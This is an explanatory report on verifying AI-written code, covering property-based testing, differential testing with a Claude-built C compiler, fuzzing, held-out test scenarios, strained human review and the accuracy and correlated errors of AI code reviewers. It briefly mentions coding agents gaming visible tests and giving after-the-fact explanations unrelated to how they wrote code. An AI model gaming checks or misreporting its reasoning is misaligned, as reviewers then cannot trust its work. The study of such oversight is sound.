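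The study covered 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and the agent wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50, chosen at random from the 80% that a model had rated highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Among reports with the highest score on a later rating scale, 18 of 21 were valid.

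If the sample represents all the reports, then at $5.56 per report, a valid bug cost about $10 and a bug worth reporting cost about $17. The sample probably makes the reports look slightly better than they are, because it left out the lowest-rated fifth.

The team reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did because of rounding errors. Another report concerned a date library's Easter function, which sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function used a different calendar, so the agent had found a reasonable rule that the code was never meant to follow.

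In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on ten harder programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and the remote-login software OpenSSH, using the models Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs after the models' training data ended. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet answered the rest.

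Maintainers confirmed almost all of the reports they had decided on. That rate isn't directly comparable with 56%, since the researchers may have filtered what they filed, and the undecided reports could turn out worse. But 65 confirmed bugs in mature software is strong evidence that the method finds real faults. The documentation supplied 78% of the properties tested, which gave the tests a source of correct answers outside the code. Undocumented software would provide much less to test against.

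### Differential testing and the Claude-written C compiler

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two programs that should behave the same way, and investigates any difference in their output. The second program might be an older version, a slow but simple version, or a competitor's product. For "days_booked", it could be a calendar library that counts the dates one by one.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an unusually ambitious use of the method. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could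 build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The test suites contained hundreds of separate cases, so each agent could work on a different failure. The kernel was harder to divide because it was a single test that either passed or failed, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as the oracle. His test program compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, the program gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the source of the problem. This let the agents look at different files and so fix different bugs at the same time. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler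 had compiled both files in a particular pair, so finding them took another round of searching.

The project had limits that the pass rates do not show. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors has a code limit of 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for that stage was over 60, so it called GCC instead. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The compiler's programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked, even after Carlini added continuous integration. He judged the code quality reasonable, but well below that of an expert.

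Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, has also reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He writes that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or Claude "will solve the wrong problem". Few projects have as much to check against as a C compiler, which has public test suites, decades-old competitors such as GCC, and large programs that visibly work or fail. A company building a new product usually has nothing like GCC to compare it with. Claude had no internet access, but its training data may well have included the source code of existing compilers, so its compiler may share some mistakes with GCC that comparing the two cannot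 reveal.

Agents can also set up comparisons of this kind themselves. In *Ephyra* (2026), people steered coding agents that used properties, simplified models and reference implementations to write tests for six open-source systems. The paper lists 167 confirmed bugs, including 63 in the database SQLite and 16 in PostgreSQL.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter those to create more inputs. Fuzzers are often used to test parsers, which read files or messages from outside the program. Examples include the parsers in Bun, the software that runs Claude Code.

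Fuzzing largely avoids the oracle problem, because a crash is almost always a fault regardless of the specification. A fuzzer needs a way to feed inputs to the program and enough computing time, but nobody has to state the correct output. However, it does not detect wrong answers that don't cause a crash. The faulty "days_booked" function could run on a billion pairs of dates without crashing.

Naziri and colleagues compared their property-testing agent with specialised fuzzers. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes, while the fuzzer GrayC and the agent each found 4. No two tools found the same crash. The fuzzers also reached more of the compilers' code, but the agent reached more of the code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Most of the agent's confirmed bugs were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss. The researchers suggest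 combining the two, with a fuzzer supplying the inputs and a model supplying rules from the documentation.

### Held-out scenarios

Held-out scenarios are tests stored where the coding agent cannot see them. Someone writes them from the original request, ideally before the code exists, and the team runs them on the finished version. For the reminder, one scenario might book a London room for 10:00 on 14 July and check that the email arrives at 09:00 London time. This would catch the fault that got past the agent's own test, because the expected time comes from the person waiting for the email.

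Keeping test scenarios hidden from the agent guards against gaming as well as honest mistakes, because the agent can't write code to fit tests it has never seen. If the team sends every failure back with full details, those details gradually reveal the scenarios to the agent, and the team needs new ones. If the team sends back too little, honest mistakes go uncorrected.

A separate model can write the scenarios, and the results from Konstantinou and colleagues suggest giving it the request without the code. This prevents faulty code from influencing the scenarios, but the two models may still make correlated errors. If neither accounts for summer time, the scenario probably won't specify a month, and the faulty code will pass.

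Few published studies seem to measure held-out scenarios in everyday development. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, measures how well agents write tests rather than code. It plants bugs that the existing tests miss, gives the agent the documentation as its only outside source of correct answers, and hides the reference solutions. A company could use the same setup to check whether its test-writing agent catches known bugs before relying on it to find unknown ones.

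## Can people review code as fast as agents write it?

Because tests miss some faults, most teams also have a person read each change before it merges. To keep up with the rate at which agents write code, reviewers must read less carefully, leave some changes unread or spend more of the day reviewing, and companies appear to be doing all three.

### What human review was for

Reviewers enforce design as well as finding faults, the best-known purpose of review. For instance, they may refuse a second copy of a function the project already has. They also learn the code by reading it, so at least two people know how each part works. Review also trains newcomers, according to older research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). In the same research, reviewers' attention is the scarce resource, and large or scattered changes use it up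 faster.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that review kept pace with writing by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. As a side effect, review taught the team how the system fitted together. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it.

Faults are harder to find when an agent wrote the code. Reviewers used to be able to take clumsy code as a sign that the programmer was unsure, but agents write tidy code whether or not it is right. Some of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues quote say that reviewers approve polished code faster for this reason. Reviewers could also ask a human author why a line was there. An agent will answer the same question, but its answer may be a plausible reconstruction unrelated to how it wrote the line.

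Design may suffer less, because a team can put its rules in the instructions the agent reads before each task. This doesn't always work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests for ignoring a project's conventions, though older models wrote those patches.

People's knowledge of the code probably suffers most. When one person writes a change and another reviews it, both understand it afterwards, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the only person who does. A junior programmer also remembers a reviewer's correction, while an agent starts its next task without it unless somebody adds it to the instructions. Catching the July fault in review depended on somebody remembering how the database stores times, and people remember such details because they once wrote or read the code.

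### A review queue

Suppose 10 engineers each open 2 pull requests a day, and each pull request takes 30 minutes to review. That makes 20 reviews, or 10 hours of work, a day. If each engineer can spend an hour and a half a day reviewing, the team has 15 hours and can keep up.

With coding agents, each engineer now opens 4 a day. The 40 pull requests need 20 hours of review, and the team still has 15, enough for 30 of them:

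backlog growth per day = pull requests opened − (review hours ÷ hours per review) = 40 − (15 ÷ 0.5) = 10

After 20 working days, 200 pull requests are waiting. If the team reviews them in order, a new one waits almost seven working days before anyone reads it, and by then other changes may have made it out of date.

The team could stop the growth by cutting each review to 22.5 minutes, merging ten pull requests a day unread, or having each engineer review for two hours a day instead of one and a half. The last option is plausible, since engineers who write less code have more time to read it. But if the agents' pull requests are also longer, each review will need more than 30 minutes.

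The numbers in the example are higher than most teams', but not far higher. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, reports that engineers on the main product at his company, Mergify, opened 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026. Mergify sells software that automates merging.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a company copes. It studies a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its internal records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

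By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI tools may not account for all of that increase, because other things at the company also changed and early adopters were already unusually productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. This is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools gave smaller effects, neither significant at the 5% level.

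Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
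| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but it seems unlikely that the extra code was so much better that it needed no extra comments. Most of it probably got a light look.

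Changes that got comments from a person still moved slowly. Before the surge, one in ten took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because fewer changes got comments from a person.

Any loss of quality was hard to detect. The merge rate was roughly steady, going from 91% to 85%, but it says little about quality once approval has become easier to get. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is better evidence, though people revert a change only if they notice a fault and would rather undo the change than repair it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Authors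 were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right.

They also describe their estimates as an upper envelope, meaning close to the best a company could expect. The company they studied was young, enthusiastic about AI and willing to pay for unlimited use, and it had many new repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%. In older ones, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. "Upper envelope" fits the output estimates better than the review estimates, because a company this confident in AI may also be unusually willing to stop reading the code it produces.

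Other teams seem to have kept reading the code and accepted the delay. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* covers research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that AI raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the average time to review and merge one by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Comments per pull request rose 35%, whereas He and colleagues found that commenting declined.

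### Who reads agents' code on GitHub

Open-source projects publish their review records, but the records are easy to misread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had reviews involving a person.

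The low overall figure seems to owe more to the kind of repository than to who wrote the code. The researchers also compared pull requests within the same repositories, where people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the 9,616 written by agents and 30.8% of the 5,574 written by people.

The content of reviewers' comments differed more. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments with text-matching rules, which agreed with hand labels for 96.5% of a sample of 800. Instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and fewer than 2% of those on people's. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code closely or may only have seen that a check failed.

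The study's rules overstate human review by putting "thanks" in the same category as a detailed criticism, and understate it by counting approval without comment as no review. About half of all pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study got approval without comment, so the 61% may include many changes that somebody looked at.

Agarwal and colleagues followed GitHub projects for longer and found that human review of agents' code became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the steady rate for pull requests by people. However, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

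*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers became less demanding as they reviewed more pull requests from agents. It followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review were 22% lower in the last tenth than in the first. The agents may have improved, in which case trusting them more was sensible. General leniency is a less likely explanation, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell.

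Agarwal and colleagues present their trend as the opposite of this one, but both could be true if more of the agents' code now gets a review while each review becomes less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request in the public repositories of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, which is consistent with less thorough reviews. Pull requests with traces of AI also had a lower review rate, typically by 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

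Other studies of public repositories differ on whether agents' code gets less discussion than people's. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents got more comments than people's did. The two studies count different kinds of pull request, and a long discussion may reflect either careful reviewers or poor code.

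### What programmers report

Agarwal and colleagues decided that such records could not explain why review was changing, so they turned to what programmers write about it. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, kept the recent ones about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then turned nearly 5,000 labels, largely by hand, into a map of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

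Most paths on the map run through the reviewer's skill and attention to a change. Heavy workloads and polished code reduce attention, while suspicion of AI increases it. The researchers also describe a vicious circle in which hurried reviewers learn less about the code and so do worse on the next change. Practitioners disagreed about whether automated reviewers make code better. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI improves or damages review depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work.

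These are opinions, some from vendors and some perhaps written by AI, and people who feel strongly are more likely to post. The researchers offer the map as a set of hypotheses and test none of them. The vicious circle deserves testing first, because a team caught in it might not notice for a year or two.

A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that many reviewers already approve code they only partly understand. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the US and Europe, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed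 its tests.

The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an automated reviewer and benefits if people believe that human reviewers are struggling. "Very confident" also excludes anyone who was fairly confident. Even so, the answers are consistent with the silent approvals in He and colleagues' data, which came from records rather than recollection.

In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, disputes this in *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI*, saying that 92% of teams release changes in batches. If approved changes are already waiting for release, faster review will only lengthen the queue. This is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't concern whether reviewers understand what they approve.

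### Ways to cut the reading

The most familiar remedy is to make changes smaller. A reviewer can hold 50 lines in mind more easily than 500, and agents can easily split their work. In practice, changes seem to be growing, and 67% of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests had become larger. Splitting also doesn't reduce total review time. If the team in the queue example divides its 40 daily pull requests into 80 that take 15 minutes each, it still needs 20 hours. Reviewers may find more faults in those hours, but they may also lose sight of how the pieces fit together.

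Reviewing changes according to risk does reduce the total review work. Osmani suggests judging a change by how much harm it would do if it failed, how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. Someone who knows the area would carefully read changes to payments, access rights or database structure. A routine update to an outside library could merge once its automatic checks pass. If half of the team's 40 pull requests are low-risk and nobody reads them, the team can use its 15 hours to spend 45 minutes on each of the other 20, which is more than each pull request got before the team used agents.

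The hard part is sorting the changes. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. The email reminder would look harmless to almost anybody, and its time zone mistake did little damage. The same mistake in the code that bills customers for their bookings could charge them for the wrong day. A team can sort changes by which files they touch, which is crude but doesn't require anyone to understand the change first.

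Teams can also review the plan instead of the code. The agent drafts a plan, and a person corrects it before the agent writes any code. Forty plans at ten minutes each would take under seven hours. Reviewing plans catches a wrong approach before it turns into a thousand lines, and gives later readers a record of what the change was for. Danjou similarly argues for asking whether the approach is right and reading less line by line.

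However, reviewing a plan exposes a fault only if the plan includes the relevant detail. A good reviewer would spot the July fault in a plan that said "treat the stored time as London time", but not in one that said "send an email an hour before the meeting". The code may also depart from the plan. And the practitioners' accounts suggest that people who review only plans gradually lose track of how the system works, even if they pay close attention.

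### Merging code that nobody has read

Some companies now leave part of their code unread by policy. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a human review their changes until their record improves.

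One argument for merging some changes without human review is that the review may offer little. A tired reviewer who approves a change after a glance adds delay and very little safety, and may leave the team believing that somebody checked. Skipping that review frees time for the changes that matter. Danjou argues that a team that doesn't trust its tests enough to merge trivial changes automatically has a testing problem, not a review problem. Results from He et al. offer some support, since human review fell by about 20 percentage points without a visible rise in reverts. Osmani points out that a lone developer with no users has no team to share knowledge with through review.

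Opponents can reply that tests are a weak substitute for reading the code. Even on a benchmark with tests from real projects, roughly one in five passing patches was wrong. Unread changes also accumulate, and a hundred small ones may each be harmless but together leave a system that nobody can repair in an emergency. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample wrote that "when no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Counting reverts within a few months would not reveal this loss of understanding.

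Choosing to leave code unread is also different from drifting into it. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, another vendor, in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. He thinks reviewers fell behind and nobody decided to skip review. CodeRabbit's policy at least specifies which changes may skip review and what happens when an engineer misuses it.

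The case for merging changes unread seems stronger than the case against it when the changes are easy to undo, well covered by tests and far from money or private data. It weakens quickly outside those limits. None of these studies compares faults in similar changes that people did and did not read, which would settle the question. A company could find out for itself with fairly little work by having someone carefully read a random tenth of its unread changes and count the faults.

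## How well does AI review code written by AI?

AI models review many changes that no person reads. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI systems ended up reviewing most pull requests. Whether this makes up for lighter human review depends on how many faults the AI reviewers find, how often they raise false alarms, and whether they overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

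### How an automated reviewer works

In the room-booking example, the reviewer starts with the diff and the pull request's title and description. It then searches the repository for functions that the change uses or affects. It might open the file that saves bookings and find that the database stores times in UTC. Next it lists possible faults, with the line and the reason for each. It might flag that the new code fails for meetings booked less than an hour ahead. It checks each possible fault against the code, drops this one after finding a line that handles such bookings, and ranks the rest by severity before posting them as comments.

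A reviewer that opens the right file has the information it needs to catch the July fault, but may still miss it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports what review agents did with changes that contained a known bug. The agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Six large models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%.

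Having the model check its own proposals seems to help it find bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews written in one pass with reviews that the model had criticised and revised. All four models tested found a larger share of the known bugs with revision, with gains of about 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model and on who scored the result.

### Recall and precision

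Recall is the share of all faults that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer finds a third of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. That makes about 17 correct alarms and 48 false ones:

precision = 17 ÷ (17 + 48) ≈ 26%

Because sound changes far outnumber faulty ones, almost three in four alarms are false, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one sound change in 20. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, about 63% of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct. A reviewer can therefore look much better on a benchmark full of bugs than in a company where most changes are sound.

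A clean review is also weak evidence that a change has no serious fault. Of the roughly 935 changes the reviewer doesn't flag, 33 contain one. That is 3.6%, compared with 5% before the review, so an unflagged change still carries about 70% of the original risk.

### How many faults reviewers find

The recall of one third in this example matches the result of a retrospective analysis by Anthropic, which found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught "roughly a third" of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had all reached production, so they were probably harder to find than most, and catching a third of them would be valuable.

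However, Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it examined, what counted as catching a bug, or how many false alarms the reviewer raised. The number of false alarms matters because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all the bugs. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, which suggests that the analysis mostly tested Claude on code that people wrote. Claude could catch a smaller share of the bugs in its own code.

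Results from outside benchmarks vary widely. Pereira and colleagues traced 174 known bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the models used to score the reviews rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged this reviewer by how sensible its comments looked would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code and Codex found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

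Yang and colleagues report much higher recall. They collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Of these bugs, 71.9% appeared in Claude Opus 5's top five findings, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. Newer models probably explain much of the difference from the results of Pereira and colleagues, whose strongest model was GPT-5.2. The study isn't fully independent of the industry, because most of Yang's co-authors work for Microsoft and the models ran in Microsoft's Copilot tool.

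The results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code than on the public changes. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public code, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen the public projects in training, including some of the fixes. Among the public changes, agents did worse on those that were large or mixed several kinds of file.

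The 71.9% figure measures only recall, the share of known bugs that Opus 5 found. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The other findings could be real bugs or false alarms, so its precision, the share of its findings that were real bugs, could be anywhere from about one in eight upwards.

Figures for precision are scarcer, and some come from people promoting their own tools. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a paper by the makers of a review tool, reports that their tool had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, while two set-ups of Claude Code had a recall of 23–29% but a precision of only 7–8%. The claim that their tool has the best balance needs independent confirmation, but the trade-off is plausible, since a reviewer that comments more will usually find more problems and be wrong more often.

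*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested reviewers on a harder kind of fault, in which the code rests on a mistaken assumption. Ten recent models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations, along with correct implementations of the same requests by the same authors. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Every model rejected wrong code at most 15 percentage points more often than correct code.

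In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, a strict reviewer at the better end of this range would find at most 28 of the 50 faults and raise about 390 false alarms, so fewer than 7% of its alarms would be correct. The July fault is also a mistaken assumption, so these results may be a better guide to such faults than benchmarks of ordinary bugs. However, the reviewers had limited information, and real projects may give them more.

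Yang and colleagues estimate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, compared with 50% for human reviewers alone. The 50% figure follows from how they built the benchmark, which takes half its bugs from human reviews and half from later repairs. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody found. The combined figure assumes that people review just as well when they can see an agent's findings. The researchers cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found.

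*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 research on models trained to criticise code. These models caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that did not exist. People working with such a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

### Review agents in real pull requests

Benchmarks can't show what happens after a review agent posts its comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 reviewed pull requests from a public collection of coding agents' work. When reviewers only commented, without formally approving the change or requesting corrections, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

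To see whether poor comments explained the difference, the researchers examined the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging. For each one, they calculated a signal ratio, the share of comments that raised a substantial problem such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. They found these comments by keyword and checked the matches by hand. The ratio was 30% or lower in 60.2% of the pull requests, and 12 of the 13 review agents averaged below 60%.

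Chowdhury and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. They didn't calculate a signal ratio for the merged pull requests, which may have received equally noisy comments. People may also ignore a pull request because they don't want the change, leaving only the agent to comment on it. In that case, lack of interest would explain both the missing human review and the low merge rate. Keywords can also miss useful comments. The most common reviewer in this sample was a GitHub security bot, which does a narrower job than a general reviewer.

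The study still gives good reason to doubt the more optimistic industry claims. Qodo, which sells a review agent, reports that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is enabled. This could mean the agent dealt with everything important, or that people stopped looking. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9–19.2% of comments from review agents.

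### Correlated errors

A common response to an unreliable reviewer is to add another, as with the paired reviewers on Bun. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same faults), then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

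Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faults. If their errors are independent, 16% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. In a set of 50 faults, one reviewer would miss 20. Adding the second would reduce that to 8 if their errors were independent but only to 14 at a correlation of 0.5, so the correlation halves the benefit of the second reviewer.

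Programmers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their faults would be independent. In N-version programming, a system runs several such programs and uses the majority's answer, so that one faulty program doesn't change the result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the faults were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe the experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

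Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of one million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry. Students working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

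Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, varying the tool, the model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance tests. In the main trial, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs, across different tools and languages, contained the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that covers three points, they calculated the circle through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line.

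Voting still helped, because it is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes. It cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from one very bad program, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of their members shared a fault, and voting can't remove a mistake that the majority makes.

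*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Taking the majority of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, where a second opinion would be most useful.

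Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models that forecast events, far above the usual range for people. Neither study measured code review, so these numbers don't belong in the formula above, but they make independent errors a poor default assumption.

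### Do models favour their own code?

A model might also judge its own code too leniently. Early studies seemed to show such self-preference, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that prefers its own answers may simply be right. *Style, Not Self* (2026) addresses this by having other models judge the same pairs of short programs. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from Claude's preference for documented code, and no significant self-preference remained after the researchers made the programs' style uniform.

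Shared blind spots are therefore probably a bigger problem than favouritism. Hiding the author's identity or tidying the code's style won't help if the reviewer doesn't recognise the fault.

### Can a team make the reviewer more independent?

The simplest option is to have the same model review the code in a new session, without seeing the conversation that produced it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. On a score combining precision and recall, new-session reviews got 28.6% and same-session reviews got 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) supports a narrower claim, that when a model reviews something twice, the second review works better in a new session.

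Konstantinou and colleagues got a clearer improvement when models wrote tests without having seen the code. But a reviewer has to read the code, and a plausible mistake in it can mislead the reviewer in any session.

Review by a different model is more promising, though the evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, one Claude review plus one from another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song is the sole author, the work has not been peer reviewed, and some records for the Claude reviews could not be verified.

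*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the draft but not run it. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
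| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably by reviewing them, so self-review can be useful. Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts more, but it was also the stronger programmer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 and broke 13, which suggests that different blind spots aren't the main benefit of having another model review the code. No combination beat Claude working alone, although a reviewer that only comments would do less damage than one that rewrites the code.

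Yang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, using agents that reviewed real changes. A coordinating agent combined three reviews into one list. When GPT-5.6 Sol did all three reviews, they caught 68.0% of the bugs that people had found before the changes were merged and 53.6% of those found afterwards. When other models did two of the three, the figures were 66.8% and 52.8%. Both arrangements did better than a single review, at more than three times the cost, but mixing models brought no further gain.

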